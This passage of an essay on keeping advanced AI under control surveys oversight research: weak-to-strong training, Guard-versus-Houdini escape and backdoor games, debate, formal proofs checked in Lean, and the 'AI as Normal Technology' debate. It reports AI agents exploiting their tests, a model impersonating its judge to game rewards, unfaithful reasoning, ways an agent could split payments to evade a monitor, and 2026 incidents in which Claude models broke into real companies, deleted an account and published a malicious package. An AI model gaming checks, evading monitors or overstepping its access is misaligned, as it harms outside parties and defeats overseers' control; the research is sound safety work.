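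The students nearly always beat their supervisors. Burns and colleagues suggest that a strong model already learned most of what it needs from its earlier training on text, so the labels only have to show it which task to do. How much of the gap the students recovered depended heavily on the task. On 22 language tasks, strong models recovered more than 20 per cent even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. In chess puzzles, larger students recovered less, and the weakest supervisors were almost no help. On the data OpenAI used to teach ChatGPT which replies people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10 per cent. This was the most worrying result because companies rely on this kind of training to make models behave as people want.

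When the gap between student and supervisor was wide, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it learned its supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues reduced the problem by also rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the typical recovery on language tasks from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent. The method lets the student overrule its supervisor, which helps if the student is more capable and shares the supervisor's aims, but not if it has other aims.

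The experiment may also have been easier than the real problem. The strong models had been trained on a great deal of text by people who could do these tasks, but no such text exists for abilities that people lack. Later theory suggests that this difference is important, because under the assumptions of *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), weak labels bring out features that the strong model has already learned. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) traces the main limits to the quality of the weak model and to strong models that fit its labels too closely.

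In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic reported a much higher figure in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Two of the researchers spent seven days improving existing methods for a pair of small models and recovered 23 per cent of the gap. The team then gave the problem to nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6, which recovered 97 per cent after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

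The agents had help that a real overseer would lack. They could submit predictions as often as they liked and have a program score them against the correct answers. They also exploited the test. On mathematics problems, for example, an agent noticed that the most common answer was often right, which let it score well without using the weak supervisor. One of their best methods also worked on new mathematics and coding data, and another worked only on the new mathematics data. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' top methods on a full-size model, Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

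### Guards and Houdinis

Besides training a system, an overseer may have to catch one that is trying to get past it. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how the overseer's chance of success changes with the gap in capability between overseer and system. They had models play games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini".

Each model received three ratings on the scale used for chess. Its general rating came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Engels and colleagues calculated its ratings for playing Guard and for playing Houdini from the results of each game, and plotted these against the general rating.

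They expected each curve to have a flat part, a slope and another flat part. A model too weak to play gains nothing from being slightly cleverer. Above some threshold, extra ability improves its play until it plays perfectly. They confirmed this pattern in a simple counting game. A gap in intelligence gives neither side an advantage in a game that both have mastered. For example, two perfect players of noughts and crosses will always draw, even if one is much more intelligent.

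The table describes the four oversight games. The last column gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the Houdini's general rating is 400 points above the Guard's.

| Game | The Guard's task | Who benefits from greater general ability | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to vote out a secret killer | Both, but Guards more | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the right side | Judges, but not debaters | 51.7% |
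| Backdoor Code | An auditor looks for a fault hidden in a program | Both, but Houdinis more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop a fictional AI from escaping | Guards, but hardly Houdinis | 9.4% |

Debate seems to be the safest of the four, but a judge tossing a coin would be right half the time, so 51.7 per cent means oversight has almost completely failed. For comparison, a chess player rated 400 points below an opponent should score about 9 per cent.

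The estimates in the table already assume that oversight is divided into the best number of steps for each game. A trusted model can check a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next, instead of the trusted model overseeing the strongest one directly. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. If one large step would succeed 40 per cent of the time, three smaller steps that each succeed 80 per cent of the time are better, because all three succeed 51 per cent of the time. If each smaller step succeeds only 70 per cent of the time, the chain succeeds 34 per cent of the time, which is worse than the single step.

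If oversight has to succeed repeatedly, the chance that it never fails shrinks over time, even if each attempt is likely to succeed. Engels and colleagues give a formula for this chance, assuming that a single failure is permanent. With a 1 per cent chance of failure each month, the chance of still being in control falls to one half after 69 months.

The percentages are less certain than they look. The models' general ratings spanned only 274 points, from 1103 to 1377, so the figures for a 400-point gap come from extending the fitted lines beyond the data. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest Houdinis won barely half their games against the weakest Guards. Stronger Houdinis did better there because they more often produced a fault that worked, not because they hid it better. Researchers also assigned the Houdinis their role, and a model might be better or worse at escaping if it had its own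 reasons to try.

The slopes are probably more informative than the percentages. In Debate and Wargames, the overseer's own ability mattered more than how far ahead the other side was. A stronger Guard (the overseer) did better, while a stronger Houdini (the model being overseen) did little better than a weaker one. Backdoor Code showed the opposite pattern, which is worrying because companies already use AI models to write a great deal of software.

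### Debate between equals

A judge who is too weak to assess a model's answer can get help from a second model. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two equally capable models argue for opposite answers while the judge decides which is right. If one model presents a calculation with 40 steps and the other objects to step 23, the judge has to check only that step. The method relies on lies being harder to defend than the truth.

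In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested how the persuasiveness of debaters affects a judge's accuracy. The debaters could read a text that the judge could not. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate. But when a single model, called a consultant, argued unopposed for an assigned answer, greater persuasiveness made the judges less accurate, because the consultants improved most when defending wrong answers.

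Results are more mixed when the debaters' only advantage is their ability. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, examines whether debate gives a weak judge better labels for a stronger model's answers. According to a summary in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), by Carro, Mester and colleagues, it does so only if the debaters can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can.

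Carro and colleagues ran experiments with 507 people, who judged claims about little-known scientific topics. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three turns of up to 100 words each. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised the share of correct judgments from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while a lone consultant produced no improvement. This is good evidence that debate can correct false beliefs. But each question had two possible answers, so 57.6 per cent is not much better than guessing. Groups whose members cast weighted votes reached 65.3 per cent.

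Weaker AI models gained less from debate than people did. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, though that drop may be due to chance. In groups of similar AI judges, correct minorities yielded to the majority more often than incorrect ones did.

Training a model on a judge's verdicts is harder than judging a finished debate, because the model can learn the judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model at Google DeepMind to solve mathematics problems, using three sources of reward.

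- An answer checker compared the model's final answer with the correct one. The model's accuracy on new problems peaked at 77.3 per cent.
- A weaker Gemini model judged the solution. Accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell.
- The same weak judge also read a critique, which the model in training wrote in the role of an opponent. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed there for much longer.

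With only the weak judge, the model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained such comments. The judge cut its own analysis from 3,000 words to 500 and approved more and more wrong answers. An overseer who saw only the rising rewards would have thought training was going well.

Debate recovered about 45 per cent of the difference between the weak judge and the answer checker, but only after some adjustment. In early trials the critic won almost every time by writing at great length, so Kenton and colleagues limited its critiques to 150 words. When they weakened the judge further by removing its private reasoning and shortening its answers, models learned to fool it sooner, and the critic began to invent quotations. Letting the first player reply to the critique made up for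 much of the judge's weakness.

These results could mean that how soon a model learns to fool its judge depends on the gap in ability between them, or that it depends on the judge's own ability. Weakening the judge both lowers its ability and widens the gap. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) points out that separating the two explanations requires an experiment with judges of different ability but similar gaps. Its main experiment had that design, but its judges were at least as large as the model in training, so judges much weaker than the model remain largely untested.

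These methods also remain experimental. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using one in production.

### Relying on a proof nobody could have found

The best case for control across a wide capability gap comes from work that is far easier to check than to produce. In a satisfiability problem, for example, the task is to find out whether some combination of true and false values for a formula's variables makes the whole formula true. With 100 variables there are about 1.3 × 10^30 combinations to try, but anyone given one that works can confirm it in moments by putting the values into the formula.

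Computer scientists had long assumed that, in the worst case, the time needed to solve such problems grows exponentially with the number of variables. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) explains this assumption and reports its refutation. The day before, on 26 October 2026, OpenAI had announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its model had found a faster method. The proof came with a version in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

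1. Someone writes the theorem, and the definitions it depends on, in Lean.
2. The AI system searches for a proof by any means it likes and writes the result in the same language.
3. A small program called the kernel checks whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. If any step fails, it rejects the proof.

The kernel contains nothing specific to satisfiability and could never have found the proof. It needs only two responses, accept and reject, so it easily achieves requisite variety. Nobody has to trust the system that produced the proof or consider its goals. The tricks that worked on the Gemini judge would fail here, because a comment claiming that the judge is convinced is not a step in a proof. Making the prover much more intelligent would give it no more influence over the kernel, unless it found a bug. Developers reduce that risk by keeping the kernel small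 enough for people to inspect and by writing independent versions of it.

People still have to check that the theorem stated in Lean is the one they care about. Stefan Szeider did this for the refutation in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found that the Lean version correctly stated the intended result, although with a weaker bound on the running time than the one in OpenAI's paper. Such a check can be fairly quick. For another release of ten mathematical results, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* notes that a reader has twelve statements to examine instead of 249 pages. Experts have to do far more without a Lean version. The same account says that in May 2026 OpenAI sent a proof about distances between points in the plane to independent mathematicians, who wrote a 19-page companion to it.

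People can check a proof and rely on its result before anyone understands why the result is true, much as an amateur can recognise checkmate. OpenAI described its October manuscripts as "raw research data" that experts still had to turn into scientific understanding. Scientific American reported in September 2026 that certification in Lean "all but guarantees" the correctness of another OpenAI proof, which shows that the equations for fluid flow can break down. Rost's worry about reasoning beyond human minds therefore has much less force in mathematics.

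The refutation narrows the theoretical difference between solving a satisfiability problem and checking a solution, but it changes nothing in practice. Szeider calculates that OpenAI's fastest method is still an exhaustive search for any problem with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

### Work without a reliable check

No small, trusted program can check most of what people want from a capable system. Tasks range from proofs, which anyone can verify, to advice about how to run a country, which is almost entirely open-ended. Between them are computer programs, which people can test on some inputs but not all, and forecasts, which they can score only after the event.

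The experiment by Kenton and colleagues suggests that AI will tend to improve more on tasks that people can check. Developers can train a model against a reliable check for a long time and it keeps learning the task, but a model trained only on a judge's opinion may start learning to please the judge instead. This is partly reassuring, because AI may be least capable in the areas where people can check it least. But in those areas a model can also become more convincing without becoming more correct, and people may not notice.

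Formal checking can be used outside mathematics only where people can state what they want. Suppose a company asks for a program that sorts a list of names, with a proof that the output is always in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list passes, because an empty list contains nothing out of order. The company also has to require that the output contain the same names as the input. Those two conditions are enough for sorting, but nobody has a complete list of conditions for a good school or a fair immigration policy, and a system that searched for omissions would find many. Wiener worried about the same problem in 1960, when he imagined a war machine whose rules for victory left out the country's survival.

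A partial check can fail in the same way. Wen and colleagues worked hard to remove shortcuts from their tests, but their agents still found some. Although the score was accurate, a high one did not prove that an agent had solved the problem the researchers cared about.

### The gap or the missing check

Kenton and colleagues' experiment offers the most useful comparison for deciding whether the gap in ability or the judge's openness to persuasion weakens control. The answer checker had no mathematical ability, so the model outmatched it by far more than it outmatched the weak judge. Yet the checker produced the most accurate model, because it could compare an answer with the correct one and could not be persuaded to change the result. Someone had to supply the correct answers first, which is possible only for problems that people have already solved, whereas Lean's kernel does not need to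 be given the answers.

The lack of a reliable check therefore seems to account for most of the loss of control, and the gap in ability matters mainly when the overseer must rely on judgment. In the off-switch game, the machine's reason to defer depends on the overseer's error rate. A good check can keep that rate low however capable the machine becomes, but an overseer who relies on judgment will probably make more mistakes as the work gets harder. I would put less weight on the exact shape of that decline in performance, because Engels and colleagues could test only a narrow range of models.

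The gap can also weaken the checks. As systems improve, people give them longer and less familiar tasks, and existing tests cover less of what could go wrong. More capable systems are also better at finding what the tests leave out. A check as complete as Lean's resists this, but few tasks allow one, and even Lean checks only the finished proof. If an AI agent broke into another company's computers to get more processing power for its proof search, Lean would still accept the proof.

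## The proposal to treat AI as normal technology

A check on an AI system's output cannot stop the system from misusing its access to computers or money, but people can restrict that access. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make such restrictions central to their version of the argument from machines, the most developed current one. Their essay "AI as Normal Technology", which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, describes AI as a tool that people can keep control of without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean minor. They mean that AI will change society over decades, as those technologies did, and that people will have many chances along the way to decide what it may do.

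Narayanan and Kapoor expect most of the protection to come from the software around a model, the organisations that use it and the law, whereas LeCun wants to build obedience into the machine itself.

### From capability to power to harm

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we should worry about power rather than intelligence. Nobody can measure intelligence on a single scale across species, and it explains less than people assume. Modern humans have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but they can change the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools.

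On this view, people lose control of AI in two steps. AI systems gain great power as they become more capable, then use it against human interests. Many researchers who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can keep very capable systems from gaining power, so they concentrate on alignment, or training a system to act as people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor think alignment is too brittle to be the main defence, so they concentrate on limiting what people connect a model to.

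"AI as Normal Technology" bases its confidence on how organisations adopt technology. A robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would then shut it down and redesign it. Nobody would put such a robot in charge of a factory. The paper's main real example is self-driving cars. Waymo expanded cautiously and has the best safety record. Cruise expanded aggressively, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture.

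The essay also gives a counterexample. Social media companies arguably neglected the harm their recommendation algorithms might do, and neither markets nor regulators corrected them quickly, partly because tracing a social harm to an algorithm is much harder than tracing a car crash to its cause. Society can therefore prevent capability from becoming power most reliably where failures are visible.

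A trial period also catches only the systems that misbehave during it. The Mamluks served al-Salih well for years before they killed his son. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that an AI system could likewise behave well during testing and misbehave later, which researchers call deceptive alignment, but they consider this an engineering problem. They expect developers to have the advantage, because developers can inspect a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to detect deception.

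The number of users matters too. Suppose 1,000 organisations use similar AI agents, and each has a 99.9 per cent chance of restricting its agent properly for a year. The chance that all of them succeed is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent. At least one will probably fail, so it matters a great deal how much damage one badly restricted agent can do. This is a good reason for resilience, the policy that Narayanan and Kapoor put first. They want governments to harden infrastructure and avoid concentrations of power, so that society can absorb failures it did not foresee.

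### Comparing AI with people who use AI

Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that AI is in any useful sense more intelligent than people working with its help. They think it is a mistake to compare a model with an unaided person, because people have always extended their abilities with tools.

The AI Futures Project, a research group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people, replied later in 2025 with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The reply borrows a joke from a 2017 paper, *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, which used the standard objections to superintelligence to argue that no machine could be larger than a human. Like intelligence, size has no single scale. A snake may be 40 feet long and six inches wide, a hot air balloon might seem to have negative size if measured by weight, and a person standing on a train is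 arguably larger than the train. A jumbo jet is still larger than a person, and the group thinks a sufficiently capable AI would be more intelligent than a person in the same plain sense.

The parody refutes the claim that superintelligence is meaningless. It is less effective against the claim about people with tools, but the train example shows what is wrong with that claim too. The person on the roof adds to the total height whether or not anybody is driving. Similarly, a person with an AI system is by definition at least as capable as the system alone, even if the person contributes nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that this has happened in chess, where the human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine. The person can direct the pair's capability only if the machine does what the person wants, which the argument from machines is supposed to establish.

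"AI as Normal Technology" attributes the machine's advantage at chess to speed, and argues that speed is irrelevant to most work. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts while people keep control of the whole. The X-29 aircraft is good evidence that this can work, but Chernobyl shows that even a fast tool that follows commands perfectly needs people to preserve its safety margin.

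Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would far outperform people at relatively few real-world mental tasks. Mathematics now looks like one of them, and speed at calculation probably does not fully explain results such as the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis.

### Methods from engineering

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that two ways of controlling AI get too much attention. One leaves every safety decision to the model's own training. The other has a person approve every action. This loses most of the benefit of automation, so either the person starts approving actions without checking them or a less careful competitor wins. They recommend methods that engineers in other fields already use.

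- Audits: before the agent starts work, and regularly afterwards, examiners test it on sample invoices, including forged ones.
- Monitoring: software watches the payments as they happen and alerts a person to unusual ones.
- Fail-safes: if the agent malfunctions, payments wait in a queue instead of going out.
- Circuit breakers: if the payments in one hour pass a set total, the bank stops them all automatically. Stock exchanges adopted such curbs after automated trading apparently contributed to a sudden crash in 2010.
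- Redundancy: a separate system checks each payment as well.
- Least privilege: the agent can pay approved suppliers but cannot add new ones, read the staff's email or change its own permissions.
- Formal verification: programmers prove mathematically that the payment software will never pay the same invoice twice.
- Reversibility: the company can cancel any payment for a day after the agent makes it.

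Research on AI safety has added methods such as agents that pass uncertain decisions to a person and simple, reliable models that oversee more capable ones. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of supervising AI and specifying what it should do.

Some of these methods do not require anyone to out-think the agent. A spending limit enforced by the bank applies however intelligent the agent is, unless the agent can alter the bank's software or persuade somebody to raise the limit. Monitoring is more vulnerable to intelligence. An agent that knows the software flags payments above £10,000 could split a fraudulent £30,000 payment into four of £7,500.

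Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of someone planning an email fraud, who might ask a model to collect public information and write a persuasive message. Neither request is harmful in itself, and the model cannot detect that the two will be combined to cause harm. They conclude that training a model to refuse harmful requests will never prevent misuse, and that most of the protection must come from email filters and similar defences. But a monitor that judges an agent's actions one at a time has the same problem, because an agent could combine permitted actions into something its owner would forbid. Controls on actions therefore work best where somebody also checks the result, as an accountant does when a company's books fail to balance.

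### Control without alignment

The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are valuable while AI is roughly as capable as people, because they buy time for better solutions. It doubts that they would hold against systems far more capable than people. It quotes a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens that good passwords are enough against every attacker except Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, which no defense can stop.

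Ordinary computer security assumes that people know which systems are on their side. A company can rely on its spam filter because the filter does not collude with spammers. Intelligence agencies cannot assume this about their staff, so they investigate loyalty as well as locking doors. If a company uses one AI system to watch another, it needs some reason to believe that the watcher is loyal, because a disloyal watcher could cooperate with the system it watches.

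In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a guide to their position in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They said that controlling AI without alignment was possible, did not seem particularly hard and needed no scientific breakthrough. They also thought the AI Futures Project had mostly failed to address their argument. The project treats self-improving AI as the central issue, while they think the limits on AI's power are mostly outside the AI and so would remain however much its design improved. They acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this would be more likely if AI learned to improve itself.

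Two months later the two sides issued a joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that alignment was unsolved and that AI systems would probably remain misaligned, often in ways that tests miss. They therefore advised people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and to deny it enough power to cause a catastrophe. They said no current system should have autonomous control of nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. They also agreed that AI would be a normal technology until it reached "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything the best people can, faster and more cheaply. They agreed that if anyone developed and deployed such systems within the next ten years, the world would not be normal at all.

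The disagreement is therefore narrower than the titles suggest. *AI 2027* expects outside controls to fail as systems become increasingly superhuman, and so treats alignment as essential. Narayanan and Kapoor think alignment is helpful, and consider strong AGI too distant to plan for in detail. Their confidence about control therefore applies mainly to the period before such systems exist, which makes it a considerably weaker answer to Hinton. How long that period will last is uncertain. The joint statement predicted that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but that prediction failed within a year, at least in mathematics.

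Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) moved a little further in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a research organisation that would, among other things, measure how close AI is to automating AI research. In the organisation's first results, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading AI agents had written. The article lists alignment as one defence among many and calls resilience the most neglected. It also assumes that very capable models will remain widely available, so the organisation will look for protections that do not depend on restricting access to them.

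That assumption matters because the two sides' precautions can conflict. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that making powerful models widely available could help society resist abuses by large companies, but could also release a superintelligent system that nobody controls. Restricting the models could reduce that danger but make corporate abuses harder to resist. Narayanan and Kapoor think a compromise is unlikely to work, though both sides support transparency requirements and whistleblower protections.

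### How quickly people grant access

The strategy depends on people being slow to give AI power, and the AI Futures Project argues that they are not. In July 2025 the social network X released an untested update to its chatbot, Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" and abused people for hours. X withdrew it briefly, and millions of people then went back to asking it factual questions. In its reply, the group also cites a survey in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. Hospitals took years to consider older prediction software, but doctors could start using a chatbot without asking anyone. The group thinks the most reckless users will determine how quickly AI is given power, and that the cautious institutions Narayanan and Kapoor studied are poor evidence of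 that speed.

They answer in their guide that these surveys count people who have tried AI and reveal little about what they use it for. The American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but its figure included doctors who used it to transcribe notes. Only 12 per cent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. Almost a year after ChatGPT began offering models that reason at length, fewer than 1 per cent of its users chose them on a given day.

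Neither set of figures measures power very well. A doctor who asks AI for a second opinion still makes the decision, so even a survey showing that every doctor does this would not show that AI had gained authority over patients. But low use is not very reassuring either, because a company can give an agent all its passwords in five minutes. Two other facts in the reply bear more directly on power. Microsoft's chief executive said that AI wrote 30 per cent of the company's code, and the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their analysis leaves out military AI, but armed forces have strong reasons to give AI power quickly.

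AI systems also sometimes get access that nobody decided to give them. Some of the AI agents that broke into real systems during tests in 2026 were connected to the internet by mistake.

### Forecasting political events

Narayanan and Kapoor tied their account to two testable predictions. One was that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting political events such as elections. They reasoned that much of politics depends on chance, and that good human forecasters already do nearly as well as chance allows.

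Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs regular contests between teams of professional forecasters and teams of the best AI programs. The table gives the AI team's average score per question relative to the professionals, where zero would be a tie. The scores are from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

| Season | AI team's score | Could chance explain the professionals' lead? |
|---|---|---|
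| Third quarter of 2024 | -11.3 | Probably not |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | -8.9 | Yes |
| First quarter of 2025 | -17.7 | Probably not |
| Second quarter of 2025 | -20.03 | Probably not |
| Spring 2026 | -1.25 | Yes |
| Summer 2026 | -0.26 | Yes |

The professionals have lost nearly all of a large lead, although four of the ten still individually beat every AI program in the summer. On another test, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI with "superforecasters", people with exceptional records of predicting events. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from July 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is sound, particularly since the prediction was about teams.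 *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, found that no claim of parity with superforecasters had been tested rigorously enough to rule out luck or accidental access to the answers.

Taken literally, the prediction has held so far, because AI seems to have caught up with the best people without clearly passing them. Alexander (2026) is more impressed, writing in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats top human performance on traditional questions. If AI programs stay level with people over the next few seasons while models improve in other ways, chance probably does set a limit near the human level.

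Evidence from betting markets is consistent with such a limit. ForecastBench shows its forecasters the current market price on some questions, and *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that no person or program had reliably improved on that price by August 2026. But the prices may already reflect most of what individual forecasters know, in which case a better forecaster than any yet tested might still improve on them.

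The reasoning behind the prediction has held up less well. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that vast amounts of computation help in chess but would not help in forecasting. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who doubted in 2025 that AI was close to human performance, has changed his mind and now considers speed AI's main advantage. De Neufville (2026) writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that an AI program can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. He works with a company that makes such programs. One such program read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government documents to answer a single question.

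Even a lasting tie would provide only limited reassurance about control. It would suggest that no system could reliably plan a long political campaign around events that nobody can foresee. But to evade an overseer, a system would need to predict things like an office's inspection routine, which is much more regular than an election. Planning also requires conditional forecasts of what would follow from different actions, and Alexander lists these among the abilities that researchers have yet to establish in AI.

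### Persuading people against their interests

The other prediction was that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that in most tests of persuasion, the subjects lose little or nothing by being persuaded. In one test, the models had to persuade people to give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do without much persuading.

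Later experiments count somewhat against the prediction. In a 2025 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Francesco Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans in short online debates when it had basic personal information about its opponent. But people lose nothing by changing their opinion in a debate. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues came closer to testing the prediction in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025). They paid people for correct answers in a quiz and had either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet try to steer them. Claude steered people to wrong answers more often than the human persuaders did, even though the humans earned bonuses for succeeding, and the people it misled earned less.

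Those subjects did act against their interests, but only because they believed a falsehood about a quiz question. Their opponents had a reason to try hard but were not trained persuaders such as salespeople or fraudsters. Nobody has shown that AI is better than a skilled fraudster at taking someone's savings, and it would be hard to design an ethical experiment to find out.

The condition about self-interest makes the prediction less useful for control than it appears. An employee who raises an AI agent's spending limit usually loses nothing by doing so. The agent would only need to convince him that the higher limit was good for the company, and a record of good work might convince him without any eloquence.

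### Behaviour that nobody specified

The engineering methods come mostly from fields where people know what each part is for. Engineers write down what a part should do, list the ways it could fail, and design the rest of the system to handle those failures. Boeing did this badly for MCAS, but investigators could still establish which sensor the software read, what it did with the reading, and how to correct it.

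Large language models do not have parts of this kind. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes a neural network as layers of simple units, each layer applying mathematical operations to the results of the one below. Developers train a language model by repeatedly giving it text with the last word missing and adjusting the network to improve its guesses. This produces billions of numbers, and no engineer assigned a function to any of them.

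Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gives a good example of how a system much simpler than a language model can fail. The medical software company Epic trained a program to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program seemed accurate in Epic's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of the cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting that doctors had recognised the illness. Investigators could find this mistake by reading the list of inputs. They couldn't check a language model this way, because its input is whatever text it receives.

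How well the methods transfer therefore depends on what they apply to. Least privilege and spending limits transfer well because engineers specify the software around the model, though not the model itself. Formal verification also works on that software and on programs that AI writes, but not on a requirement such as "deal fairly with suppliers", which nobody can state mathematically.

Redundancy carries over poorly from machines to AI if the copies make the same mistakes. Suppose three checkers vote on each invoice, the majority decides, and each checker wrongly approves 1 per cent of forgeries. If their errors are independent, the vote will approve about 3 forgeries in 10,000. But three copies of one model may all be fooled by the same forgeries, in which case the vote will approve 100 in 10,000, as many as a single checker would. Models from different companies would be better, but their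 errors are unlikely to be fully independent because they learn from much of the same text.

Better explanations of how models work would make more of this engineering possible, and researchers have made limited progress towards them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the steps by which a small Claude model produced particular answers. When it added 36 and 59, one path through the network estimated the size of the total while another worked out the last digit. When the model was asked how it had done the sum, its answer described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. The tracing method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and it explained single answers rather than the model's behaviour in general.

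Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which makes it easier to read, but the written account is not always complete. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints into test questions and looked for cases in which a hint changed a model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. In 2026 developers still relied mainly on testing to find out what their models would do, and a test can cover only the situations that somebody thought to include.

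Engineers manage with materials they only partly understand by allowing a generous margin. They load samples of concrete until they break, then design the bridge for much smaller loads. This works because the next batch of concrete will be about as strong as the last, but the next AI model may be far more capable than the one the company tested. Within nine months, for example, a knight's advantage stopped being enough for Leela's opponents. A company that replaces its payment agent with a new model would need to test its restrictions again, even if it had not changed the software around the agent.

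## AI agents that broke into real systems during tests in 2026

A company can also lose control of a model while testing it. In 2026, several AI developers and a British government institute found that models taking security tests had attacked real organisations outside the tests. These models had nearly all the features that might distinguish intelligent systems from machines. They pursued goals, could take actions nobody had listed beforehand, behaved in ways that training had produced, and worked for hours without anyone checking what they did.

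The incidents could resemble industrial accidents, in which a machine does harm because a safeguard is missing, or the work of an opponent that looks for ways around safeguards. Adding the missing safeguard prevents the same accident from recurring, but an opponent will look for another gap.

### Four break-ins by Claude models

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information called the flag. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four that went wrong. In each, the instructions said that the model was in a simulation without internet access, but it could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests. The instructions also didn't limit where the model could look for the flag.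 Anthropic ran the tests without the filters that normally block hacking, to measure what the models could do.

In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, so it could no longer complete the exercise. It tried to give up, but a fault in Anthropic's software stopped the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times during the run. Meanwhile, it searched more widely, broke into an outside organisation's machine, and read one person's private information.

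Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag on its assigned target, then came across a real company with almost the same name. It wrote in its reasoning that the company's website was real, but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It downloaded user records and deleted a user's account. Four separate runs of this test attacked the same company.

An internal research model lost its target when the test machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. It ran experiments to find out whether it was on the real internet, and wrongly concluded that it was in a sealed copy. It then broke into a company's systems, but stopped when it recognised the company's name.

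The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models. It published a malicious package in a public library of Python software, expecting the fictional company to install it. It had first written that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then decided that the internet was simulated. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, all probably run by security firms that scan new software. One of these systems leaked credentials, which the model used to enter the firm's database. The library removed the package within an hour.

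| Model | How it described its targets | What ended the run |
|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | It used up its allowance of text |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company taking part in the exercise | The company's system stopped responding |
| Internal research model | Simulated at first, then real | It stopped attacking by itself |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Simulated | The session timed out |

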